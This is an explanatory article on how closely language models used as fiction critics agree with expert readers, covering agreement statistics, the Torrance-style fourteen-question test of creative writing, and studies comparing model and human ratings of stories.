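# Agreement between language-model critiques of fiction and expert literary judgment

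## What is being compared, and how agreement is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can answer questions, write stories and comment on stories. Since at least 2023, researchers have also used language models as judges of fiction. They give a model a story and a question, such as how original the story is on a scale of 1 to 5, and record its answer in place of a human reader's. A "model critic" is any language model asked to score, rank or comment on fiction. An "expert" is a person with professional or advanced training in writing, editing, criticism or the teaching of writing.

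Measured agreement between model critics and experts depends heavily on what the model produces, which humans supply the standard, and how researchers calculate agreement.

### Who uses model critics, and why

Expert reading is slow and expensive. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues hired writers, writing teachers and literary agents to read sets of four short stories and answer fourteen yes-or-no questions about each story. They allowed each reader 2 to 2.5 hours per set and paid $80 for it. Having three experts read each of the 48 stories took 36 sittings, which came to $2,880 and at least 72 hours of work.

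Model critics cost so much less than experts that they can be used to train other models, which would be impractical with expert readers. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write long stories by reinforcement learning. The model writes several stories for each prompt, a judge scores each one, and the training procedure makes writing like the higher-scoring stories more likely. The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and its scores cost about $60 for the whole run. The paper's settings (160 steps, a batch of eight prompts, six stories per prompt) imply about 7,700 scored stories. At the $20 a story that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid each reader, one expert opinion per story would have cost about $154,000.

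When a judge is used to train a model, the judge's preferences shape the model's prose. Rajendhran and colleagues had their judge reward qualities such as voice, pacing and emotional richness, and noticed that models trained towards these goals drifted into purple prose. They added a penalty for overwrought language, but their two human annotators still found the finished model's writing heavy and full of jargon in places. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that model judges may share blind spots, such as preferences in prose style.

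Other groups first build a model to judge stories. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, which learns from preferences between texts to score new ones, and used it to train a story-writing model. Researchers also use model critics to compare systems. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of having models revise one another's science fiction, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the results from 0 to 5. Nine student annotators, none of them recruited as experts, provided the human check.

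Publishing is further behind. The Bookseller's *Agents wary after MyPoolitzer launches AI-assisted submissions software at Frankfurt* describes a product that automatically assesses the quality of manuscripts, and reports that agents doubted a machine could recognise talent. The subtitle of Jane Friedman's *AI & the Slush Pile* says the trade is experimenting a lot but has not yet implemented anything.

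### Scores, choices and critiques

A model critic can produce a score, a choice between two texts, or a written critique. Good performance at one of these is weak evidence of good performance at another.

Scores are convenient because researchers can average them, but they bunch together. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and a model rate 100 human-written and 100 machine-written stories on eleven qualities. On six of the eleven, including originality, the model gave every machine-written story full marks, while the human averages ranged from about 3.1 to 3.6 out of 5. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are so crowded at the top of the scale that they no longer distinguish one story from another.

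Pairwise comparison avoids ceiling effects because the judge has to prefer one text. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a test of 2,480 story pairs, with Reddit users' preferences as the human standard. But a choice between two stories doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either is any good. Guessing also gets about half the answers right, so the accuracy scale effectively starts at 50%.

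A critique names a story's strengths and faults, which is what a working writer needs. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) cite earlier research finding that model feedback is often generic, hard to act on, and wrong about which problem matters most. A score would not reveal any of these failings. An editor and a model might both give a story 3 out of 5, the editor because the ending is unearned and the model because the sentences are long. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore required a written reason with every yes-or-no answer.

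### Experts, lay readers and the market

The human judgments used for comparison vary just as much. Chakrabarty and colleagues based their standard on the Consensual Assessment Technique, a method from creativity research whose premise is that the most valid measure of creativity in a field is the collective judgment of its experts. Their ten judges were four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents, and four writers with a master's degree in fine arts.

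Lay readers, such as crowd workers and forum voters, cost less than experts, and they are the right standard if the question is what most people enjoy. But they have a poor record as substitutes for experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowd workers struggled to tell machine-written stories from human ones, while English teachers could. They also cite an estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers now use language models to do their paid tasks. When they do, a rating recorded as human may come from a model, and a high agreement figure partly measures agreement between models.

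Sales, prizes and publication offer a third standard, which is convenient because the judgments already exist. But a book's record reflects market forecasts and a good deal of revision as well as literary merit. According to New Statesman (2026), agents pick books that they expect to succeed commercially or artistically, and help authors through rounds of edits before any publisher sees the text. Each judgment is also made only once. Prizes, for example, don't have a second jury judge the same books, so there is usually no way to estimate how repeatable the verdict was.

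### Originality, voice, subtext and pacing

Four qualities recur in these comparisons, and researchers do not always mean the same thing by them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues split originality into three questions: whether a reader takes away a new idea, whether the writing is free of clichés, and whether the form is new. In a story about a widow's grief, it would be a cliché for her to find her husband's letters in the attic and weep over them. It would be more original for her to keep paying for his gym membership because the gym texts "We miss you, Martin" once a month.

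Voice is the distinctive manner of a narrator, character or author in the prose. "The 14 was late again, which it does on purpose, ask anybody on this road" gives a sense of the person speaking, while "The bus came at 8.40, fifteen minutes late" only reports the delay. Chakrabarty and colleagues' closest question covers only whether a story presents diverse perspectives and makes unlikeable characters convincing. Rajendhran and colleagues' scoring guide includes stylistic distinctiveness, which is closer to the ordinary sense of voice.

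Subtext is meaning that a story conveys without stating it. For example, a mother irons the same shirt three times the night before her son emigrates, and asks him whether it rains much over there. She never says she is afraid of losing him, so the reader has to infer it. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their test for subtext "rhetorical complexity."

Pacing is how a story stretches or compresses time and spaces out its events. A writer might give three pages to a woman's walk from her car to her father's front door, and one sentence to the eleven years she did not visit. If the proportions were swapped, the events would stay the same, but the story would be about her absence. Good pacing therefore depends on whether the proportions suit the story, and Chakrabarty and colleagues ask whether the handling of time feels "appropriate and balanced".

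Narratology, the study of narrative structure, separates a story's events from the telling of them. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, treat voice and the arrangement of time as part of the telling. A judge that attends mainly to plot would miss both. Liu and colleagues also recommend measuring such attributes one at a time rather than using a single benchmark for "narrative quality".

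### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

The simplest measure is the percentage of stories on which two judges give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when one verdict is much more common than the other.

If two judges each pass 90 of 100 stories, chosen at random without reading them, the chance that both pass a given story is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The chance that both fail it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. They will agree on about 82 of the 100 stories by chance alone, so this high rate of agreement is not evidence that they judge fiction similarly.

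Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides the result by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random judges this is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. The same 82% can also reflect real agreement, if the judges pass only half of the stories:

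| Stories each judge passes, of 100 | Stories on which they agree | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 82 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 82 | 50 | 0.64 |

The middle row is near the level of agreement that experienced human readers reach on questions of craft. The experts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged 0.41. Variants of kappa handle more than two judges, or give partial credit when two scores on a scale are close.

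For scores, researchers more often use a rank correlation, which measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the same stories, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), an early comparison of models with English teachers, explains that correlation shows whether a story that one judge rates higher also gets a higher rating from the other, without requiring their scores to match as exact agreement does.

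Two measures of agreement between rankings are common, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. If one judge ranks five stories A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, they agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs and disagree on two. Kendall's tau is therefore (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. Spearman's rho is based on the difference between each story's positions in the two rankings, and is 0.8 here. A tau from one study therefore cannot be compared directly with a rho from another. Tau is easier to interpret. Without ties, a tau of 0.31 means that the judges order about 66 pairs in 100 the same way, compared with 50 expected by chance. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves rather than the rankings, and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

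All three measures are unaffected by how generous a judge is. If one judge scores every story two points higher than another does, their scores still correlate perfectly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models as judges and found that they scored above the human raters by an average of 23 and 9.5 points. Their Pearson correlations with those raters were 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, but their correlation with each other was 0.53. Agreement between models is therefore no substitute for agreement with people, since the models may share a tendency that human readers lack.

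*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum correlation for studies that combine human and model ratings. It considers a model judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2, which means a correlation below about 0.45. Both models in the previous example fall below this minimum.

### The cap set by expert disagreement

Interpreting the top of the agreement scale takes as much care as interpreting the bottom, because experts disagree with one another and a model can't agree perfectly with all of them.

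A panel's average score for a story can be treated as the story's merit plus noise from mood, fatigue, and who happened to be on the panel. The panel's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from merit. A perfect judge, one that reports merit exactly, would have a correlation with the panel equal to the square root of the reliability, because no judge can predict the noise in the panel's scores. This is the upper limit on a judge's correlation with the panel, so a reliability of 0.49 gives a limit of 0.70. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states this limit for averaged human ratings in general.

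A model that correlates at 0.50 with such a panel has therefore reached about 71% of the highest possible correlation (0.50 / 0.70). If the cap isn't reported, 0.50 looks mediocre. Adding readers raises the cap. By the standard formula for averaging independent raters, doubling the panel raises its reliability from 0.49 to about 0.66 and the cap from 0.70 to 0.81.

Low reliability is normal when a task calls for interpretation. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which studied qualitative research rather than fiction, single human raters had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55, though their averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. In *POLARIS*, the averaged overall scores of the two annotators had a reliability of 0.54, which limits any judge's correlation with those scores to about 0.73.

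The cap is the limit for a perfect judge, which is too strict a target if the aim is to replace one human reader. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how large the gap between these two standards can be. In the spoken-language tests it covers, 80 raters scored each speaker for fluency. Their average was so stable that the cap was 0.99, but a typical single rater correlated with the average at only about 0.62. A model at 0.65 would have been slightly better than one trained rater, though far from perfect. To measure the single-rater standard fairly, researchers compare each rater with the average of the others, because including a rater's own scores in the average would inflate the correlation.

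The formula treats every disagreement between experts as error in measuring a single true merit, but some disagreement about fiction is a matter of taste. One editor may prefer restraint and another exuberance, without either being mistaken. The average of their scores may describe a preference that nobody holds. A model could match one of these editors closely and still agree poorly with the panel's average, so individual experts' scores are worth publishing alongside the averages.

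### Mixed pools and the agreement within each group

Many studies pool published human stories with machine-written ones. If the experts strongly prefer one group, a judge that can only tell the groups apart will appear to be judging literary quality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' collection holds 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, which passed on average 11.9 of the fourteen questions, and 36 machine-written stories, which passed about 3.1. Suppose the experts' totals vary within each group by a standard deviation of 2 (an assumption for this example). A judge that recognised the magazine's stories by some surface habit of style, and gave each of them 12 and every other story 3, would then correlate with the experts at 0.88. Yet its scores would not rank the stories within either group.

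Pairwise choices have the same weakness. In a pool of 50 magazine stories and 50 machine-written ones, about half of all possible pairs contain one of each. If experts always prefer the magazine story in these mixed pairs, a judge that does the same and chooses at random in the other pairs will agree with them about 75% of the time overall.

A pooled correlation can also be misleadingly low. If a model prefers machine-written prose and the experts prefer the magazine's stories, the correlation across the whole pool can be strongly negative even if the model ranks the stories sensibly within each group.

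Grouping the stories by prompt, a common refinement, does not help here. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) defines two ways of calculating agreement. Story-level correlation compares the different systems' stories for each prompt, then averages over prompts. It is the relevant measure when a judge's scores will be used to train a model. System-level correlation first averages each system's scores over all its stories, so it suits comparing systems. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' design, every prompt has one magazine story and three machine-written ones. If each story's total exactly equalled the average for its source, the judge that only recognises the magazine story would reach a story-level correlation of about 0.96.

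Calculating agreement separately for each source helps. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that machine translation research, which has met the same problem, calls this grouping by system, as distinct from grouping by item or not grouping at all. Translation researchers also use "sentinel" metrics to test measures of agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that scores a translation using only the original text. If a measure of agreement ranks that metric highly, the measure is faulty. A judge of fiction that is given only the source of each story would serve the same purpose.

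Some studies of fiction do separate the groups. The 2023 comparison with English teachers calculated Kendall's tau separately for human-written and machine-written stories. Tutone and colleagues also calculated it separately for their human-written stories, where the highest tau on any of the eleven qualities was 0.31, for elaboration. Tau often could not be calculated for the machine-written stories because the judge gave them all the same score, such as 5, and so did not rank them.

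Separate figures for each group will usually be lower than pooled ones, and part of the drop does not reflect worse judgment by the model. Stories within a group resemble each other more, so the same amount of noise in the experts' scores makes up a larger share of the variation. In the worked example, the experts' totals have a variance of about 18 over the whole pool and 4 within each group. If noise accounts for 2, reliability is 0.89 for the pool and 0.50 within a group, and the cap on the correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.4 among magazine stories should therefore be compared with 0.71.

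## Writers and models answering the same questions about a story

Asking model critics and experts the same narrow questions can show where they disagree. In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts and three language models answer fourteen yes-or-no questions, which they named the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), about the same stories. The models' answers bore almost no relation to the experts'. Researchers have since built automatic judges that use the same questions, but have checked them against experts much less thoroughly.

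### Where the fourteen questions came from

The name comes from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a 1966 psychological test in which people do tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object. Examiners score their responses for fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how varied), originality (how rare) and elaboration (how detailed). Nobody can observe the thinking behind a story published years ago, or a language model's thinking, the way examiners observe people taking the test, so Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the four headings and looked for questions about the finished text.

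The researchers recruited eight people to propose measures: two professors and a lecturer in creative writing, three students on master's courses in fiction, a novelist for young adults and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to list up to five measures under each heading, without a story to refer to. They then read a story from *The New Yorker* and revised their lists, which produced 126 suggestions in total. Three of the researchers sorted these into fourteen groups and kept the most fully worded suggestion in each. GPT-4 rephrased any that were not already questions.

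Support for the questions was uneven. Six of the eight contributors raised character development and five raised clichés, but only one, the lecturer, raised endings. The lecturer was also the only one to propose the question about balancing a character's inner life with outward action, and contributed to at least ten of the fourteen groups. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the panel was narrow and leaned towards "highbrow" literary fiction. They give examples of good work that could score poorly on the questions, such as a story confined to one viewpoint or one that closely follows a traditional mythic structure.

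GPT-4 also drafted the explanation that accompanies each question, and three experts checked and edited these drafts. Both the human readers and the models therefore worked from explanations that GPT-4 had helped to write.

### How the test treats pacing, voice, originality and subtext

Two questions concern pacing: how the story handles time, and whether it balances scene (events shown as they happen) with summary. One of the ten experts who later used the test said it is hard to discuss one without the other.

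The TTCW hardly tests prose voice, so its results don't show whether a model can judge it. The category called "perspective and voice flexibility" is about inhabiting the minds of different characters. A story that moves between five characters in identical flat prose could pass, while one told by a single narrator in a wonderful idiom of his own could fail. Two of the ten experts proposed adding a question about consistency of voice and diction. One of them, a lecturer, called voice "a crucial aspect of high-quality writing" that the questions overlook.

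One of the three originality questions is whether the story is original and "without any cliches". If readers took this literally, a story with a single cliché would fail. The models received a softer version, with instructions to list the clichés and consider whether they harmed the piece before answering.

The subtext question has a different problem, which is that its wording doesn't fit a yes-or-no answer. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the test as asking whether a story works on "multiple 'levels' of meaning", but the question given to the experts and models asks whether any passages involve subtext and, if so, whether it enriches the story's setting or feels forced. If a couple in a story announce that they are separating and explain exactly why, there may be no subtext to call forced, and the reader has to guess that the answer should be no. The experts seem to have guessed the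 same way, since this question produced some of their highest agreement.

### The experts' answers

The twelve human stories appeared in *The New Yorker* between 2020 and 2023, and their authors include Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise each plot in one sentence, then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 to write a story from the summary. The models' stories tended to be 20 to 50% shorter than requested, so the team asked for longer versions, up to 20 times, until each story was within 200 words of the original's length.

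None of the ten experts had helped to devise the questions. Three of them read each group of four stories in shuffled order, without the authors' names. The table shows the share of yes answers, with the three models' stories averaged together, and how much the experts agreed with one another. The last column is calculated from the published pass rates, as explained below.

| Question | Magazine stories, % yes | Machine stories, % yes | Expert kappa | Kappa from source alone |
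|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the elements form a satisfying whole? | 92 | 37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Is the handling of time balanced? | 94 | 41 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Do scene and summary balance? | 92 | 39 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Is the use of metaphor, idiom or allusion sophisticated? | 89 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Does the ending feel earned? | 92 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Do inner life and outward action balance? | 92 | 24 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
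| Are there diverse, convincing perspectives? | 72 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Are the turns surprising and appropriate? | 89 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Is the form original? | 64 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Is the story free of clichés? | 92 | 22 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Would a reader take away a new idea? | 75 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Is the world believable to the senses? | 94 | 39 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Is each character complex enough? | 61 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
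| Is there subtext, and does it enrich the story? | 89 | 6 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Subtext separates the two groups more than any other quality. One expert quoted a machine-written scene in which a couple at the end of a holiday tell each other that they have grown closer, have been avoiding the inevitable and cannot pretend it never happened. He thought this was clumsy exposition for the reader's benefit and that no two people would talk to each other this way. Pacing separates the groups less. The experts approved of the handling of time in 61% of Claude's stories and 53% of GPT-4's, but in only 8% of GPT-3.5's.

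The magazine's stories did worst on character, form and perspective. A professor on the panel said that excellent stories often failed the questions about form and multiple viewpoints. A no on these questions is therefore a weaker criticism than a no on the question about the ending.

After answering the questions, each expert ranked the four stories and guessed who had written them. The magazine story came first in 89% of the rankings, and GPT-3.5's came last in about two-thirds.

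### How much the experts agree once the source is known

An average kappa of 0.41 may be a weaker human standard for individual questions than it looks, because the two kinds of story are so unequal that the experts could reach that figure without agreeing about any particular story.

The experts' kappa for subtext was 0.66. It would be about 0.65 if each expert's answer depended only on who wrote the story and was otherwise random. Two experts would then each say yes to 89% of the magazine stories, and so would agree on about 80% of them (0.89² + 0.11²). The same calculation for the other three sources brings the average agreement to about 86%. Chance agreement for the whole collection is 60.5%, so kappa would be (0.86 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605), or about 0.65.

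The last column of the table repeats this for every question. It averages 0.40, almost exactly the experts' average. On most questions the experts agreed that the magazine stories were good and that GPT-3.5's were bad, but the published figures give little evidence that they agreed on which of Claude's stories had better pacing or which of the magazine's had richer subtext. With three readers per story and twelve stories per source, small differences between the last two columns aren't meaningful. The clear exception is the question of whether a reader would take away a new idea, where the experts' agreement was 0.66 and the source accounts for only 0.43. Agreement on the question about perspectives was also somewhat higher than its source figure.

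Chakrabarty and colleagues put more weight on the total number of questions a story passes, and they recommend using all fourteen questions together. The experts' totals had a correlation of 0.69 with one another, but the same doubt applies to this figure. The average totals were 1.2 for GPT-3.5, 3.9 for GPT-4, 4.2 for Claude and 11.9 for the magazine. These differences alone would produce a correlation of 0.69 if individual totals varied around their source's average with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The team released all 2,016 answers, so other researchers can calculate the agreement within each source.

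Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) applies this idea by fitting a judge to individual experts, using their written explanations, instead of applying one standard to everyone.

### The models' answers

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude then judged the stories using the same test. They received the same explanations as the experts and were instructed to reason before answering. For pacing, for example, they had to list the scenes that compress or stretch time and argue whether each one succeeds. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared each model's answer with the majority verdict of the three experts who had read the story.

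| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying whole | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Handling of time | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Scene and summary | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Metaphor, idiom, allusion | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Ending | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inner life and outward action | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Perspectives | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Turns | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
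| Original form | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Free of clichés | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| New idea | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Believable world | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Characters | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Subtext | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average kappa | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

These figures are very low for what should have been an easy test. A judge that answered yes for every magazine story and no for every machine-written one would have reached a kappa of about 0.80 with a single expert on subtext and 0.39 on pacing. Its average over the fourteen questions would have been about 0.55, whereas GPT-4 averaged 0.04. The models were not responding to the difference in quality that was obvious to the experts.

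Several of GPT-4's kappa scores are exactly zero, including those for pacing and subtext. Kappa is zero whenever a judge gives every story the same answer, so a likely explanation is that GPT-4 said yes to nearly everything on these questions. In an example consistent with this, GPT-4 was asked about subtext in the magazine's story of a couple's last beach trip. It pointed to the man's failure to notice that the woman had been in the water, and read it as emotional distance. One expert chose the same exchange and read it in much the same way. GPT-4 could evidently describe subtext when a story had it, but its answers across all 48 stories did not separate the stories with subtext from those without it.

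Claude's negative figures on pacing, and on scene and summary, are harder to explain. They mean that Claude disagreed with the experts more often than it would have by chance. Since the experts strongly favoured the magazine's stories on both questions, Claude probably passed the machine-written stories more often than the magazine's.

The models came closest to the experts on clichés, the only question on which agreement exceeded 0.1 for all three. They did no better than chance on metaphors, even though a metaphor, like a cliché, is visible in a single phrase, whereas pacing depends on the whole story. Visibility in a single phrase therefore doesn't seem to explain the models' better results on clichés. The experts complained that machine-written metaphors were overwrought or meaningless. A judge that mistakes ornament for sophistication would accept such metaphors, and Chakrabarty and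 colleagues note that GPT-4 makes this mistake as a writer.

The evidence that experts agree about individual stories is strongest for the question on originality of ideas, so that question provides the firmest standard for judging a model. GPT-4 scored −0.01 on it and Claude scored 0.18.

### Objections to the comparison

All three models were available by 2023, so their failure is weak evidence about the judgment of a model released in 2026. One of them was the weakest writer in the study by a wide margin. Prompting may also have contributed to their failure. Chakrabarty and colleagues added example answers from experts for only a couple of the questions, and saw no significant gain.

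*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that using stories of such high literary standing may exaggerate the gap between people and machines, and that the collection contains no ordinary human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur stories, but decided that recruiting amateurs would be expensive and that crowd workers might submit machine-written text. Repeatedly lengthening the machine stories could also have made them worse. Experts complained that stories continued past their endings and that plots circled back, both natural results of asking a model to lengthen a finished story.

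The experts may have marked stories down because they recognised machine prose, but this can't account for all of the low marks. They attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, and several had noticed repeated wording such as "inky" skies and "tendrils". But they attributed Claude's stories to an amateur more often than to AI, and still gave them passing answers on only 30% of the questions.

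These criticisms of the stories mainly call into question the size of the gap between human and machine writing. They explain less of the models' poor agreement with the writers, because differences in quality between the stories should have made agreement easier. But the published kappas are consistent with a model ranking the magazine's stories sensibly while preferring machine prose overall.

### Reruns on the machine-written stories

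Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used the same stories and expert answers but removed the most unequal comparison. They tested only how well a model ranked the three machine-written stories for each plot, which gives three pairs for each of the twelve plots, or 36 in total.

Ten models were first given the original prompts. The best, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, ordered 23 of the 36 pairs (64%) as the experts had. Kendall's tau ranged from −0.38 for ChatGPT to 0.22 for Claude 3 Opus. Newer models generally did better than older ones, though Claude 1.3 also reached 64%. The summary figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, 42% and 33%, conflict with the plot-by-plot results, which average 61% for both.

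Li and colleagues then changed the task. For each of the fourteen questions, the model compares the machine-written story with the magazine story on the same plot, using a five-step scale from significantly better (+2) to significantly worse (−2). It compares them twice, in opposite orders, to offset any preference for whichever comes first. The machine-written story passes a question if its two scores add up to at least −2, so it can be rated slightly worse than the magazine story both times and still pass. Stories are ranked by the number of questions they pass.

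With this method, Claude 3.5 ordered 27 of the 36 pairs (75%) correctly, and its tau rose from 0.13 to 0.44. GPT-4o reached 72%, and the open model Qwen2-72B reached 61%.

Claude 3.5's improvement amounts to four of the 36 pairs. Three pairs from the same plot are not independent, but even if all 36 were, the 95% range around 75% would run from about 59% to 86%. Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark of −2 using the same stories they used to measure the result. Claude 3.5's rank correlation with the experts (Spearman's rho) is 0.49 with a pass mark of −2, 0.20 with −3, and 0.30 with 0.

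Most of the gain does not depend on the magazine story either. When Li and colleagues removed it and had Claude 3.5 analyse each story before answering, the correlation was 0.45. In a second collection, which used GPT-4's stories as the reference, GPT-4o scored 0.70 with the method and 0.69 without it.

The mixed-pool trap also applies here on a smaller scale, because two of the three pairs for each plot include a story by GPT-3.5, which the experts liked least. Suppose the experts' totals placed it last for eight of the twelve plots and second for the other four. A judge that always put it last and guessed between the other two would order about 26 of the 36 pairs correctly, or 72%. So the 75% may show only that Claude 3.5 can recognise the worst of three writers. Li and colleagues report agreement for the totals but not for individual questions, so it is unclear whether the newer models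 had improved on pacing or subtext.

*CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of tests for creativity in several fields, keeps only the questions on which the experts' kappa was at least 0.4 and its judge model passed a test of alignment with the human annotators. The first condition removes eight of the fourteen questions, including both on pacing, and leaves those on endings, perspectives, subtext and the three kinds of originality. Leaving out questions that divide the experts makes sense for a dependable score, but the threshold applies to agreement over the whole collection, so it favours questions whose answers differ between the magazine's stories and the models'. The subtext question is well above the threshold, though the source of the stories accounts for nearly all of the experts' agreement on it.

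### Reviews with no human readers

The largest use of the TTCW so far involves no expert answers. Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026), in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, built a collection of 263,911 stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words, each with a review covering all fourteen questions. They replaced the yes-or-no answers with a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means ready for publication. They built the collection to train small models to write such reviews.

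Three models scored the stories. Qwen3-Next-80B gave a 10 in 93% of cases, and Liu and colleagues dropped it. The other two used more of the scale but agreed little, and the reliability of their averaged scores was only 0.21. This measure falls even when one model simply gives higher scores than the other, so their rankings may agree somewhat better than it suggests. Even so, the scores are a weak basis for a standard that other models are supposed to learn.

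Another model combined the two sets of comments into a single review. Liu and colleagues used a separate model to check 700 of the combined comments, and it classified 73% as making only claims consistent with the story. The comments had been more accurate before they were combined, at 91% for one reviewer and 83% for the other.

Small models trained on these reviews learned to imitate some scores better than others. Qwen3-8B's weighted kappa with the combined scores was 0.73 for the sensory world and 0.71 for endings, but only 0.36 for pacing and 0.15 for surprising turns. When Liu and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning before the review, it also got stuck repeating itself on the pacing question in about 11% of stories. The prompt for that question still asks for a list of scenes that compress or stretch time, as the 2023 version did, and nearly all of the repetition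 failures came from lists of this kind.

The small models were learning to match other models, so none of these figures measures literary judgment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the reviews as automatically constructed rather than verified by people.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have put the fourteen questions to 2026 models and compared their answers with experts'. Tutone and colleagues had their judge rate fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration on a scale, rather than answer the TTCW's questions about craft. *NarrativeLoom* (2026), which compares story-writing systems, gave the TTCW's questions to four experienced creative writers, split into pairs, who assessed 40 stories in total. Both writers in each pair read the same 20 stories independently and also chose the better story from each set of two. Those stories would be a useful test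 for a current model because none comes from *The New Yorker*.

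## Panels and models rating the same stories

In rating studies, people and models score the same stories on a scale, usually from 1 to 5. The earliest studies found that models ranked story-writing systems much as people did. Later studies found only weak agreement about individual stories. In some, models and people also disagreed on average scores, because the models scored machine-written stories far above human-written ones that readers liked as much or more. Most of the human raters were not experts in fiction, which limits what the studies can show about literary judgment.

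### Why early results favoured the models

In 2023, Chiang and Lee published one of the first studies to suggest that a language model could stand in for a human rater. They hired three English teachers to rate 200 stories by users of Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 200 by GPT-2, a model from 2019. The teachers scored each story for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to its prompt. They rated the human stories higher, and so did the two strongest models in the study, ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

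English teachers are well qualified to judge grammar and cohesion, but their job doesn't require experience writing or editing fiction. The task was also fairly easy. GPT-2's stories often become incoherent within a few paragraphs, so preferring the human stories took little literary judgment. Agreement about individual stories was mostly weak, and was strongest on relevance to the prompt.

In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel used a larger collection that Chhun had published with other colleagues in 2022. Its 1,056 stories come from 96 prompts, each answered by one person and ten story-writing systems. Three crowd workers had rated each story on six qualities, including surprise and complexity, so the models were compared with lay readers rather than experts. Models ranked the systems better than earlier automatic measures did, but they were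 much less reliable on single stories and explained their ratings poorly.

An invented example shows how a model can rank systems exactly as readers do but rank individual stories no better than chance. Three systems, A, B and C, each write one story for each of the same four prompts. In each cell, the first number is the readers' score and the second is the model's.

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
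|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 2, 5 | 4, 5 | 4.00, 4.50 |
| B | 3, 5 | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3.25, 3.75 |
| C | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 2.25, 2.75 |

The model's and readers' average ratings rank the systems in the same order, so system-level agreement is perfect, but story-level agreement averages zero. Each prompt gives three pairs of stories, and the model orders only six of the twelve pairs as the readers do. Kendall's tau is 1/3 for two prompts and −1/3 for the other two. On the second prompt, the story the model rates highest is the one readers liked least.

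The model's errors on single stories largely cancel out when its scores are averaged. With 96 stories per system, a model that is typically off by one point on each story would be off by only about 0.1 in its average for each system. A model that scores single stories poorly is therefore still useful for comparing systems, as long as its errors are random.

Averaging scores doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference. If a judge gives an extra point to every story with ornate descriptions, a system that writes ornately will average one point higher, however many stories it writes.

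### Five-sentence stories by sixty people and sixty models

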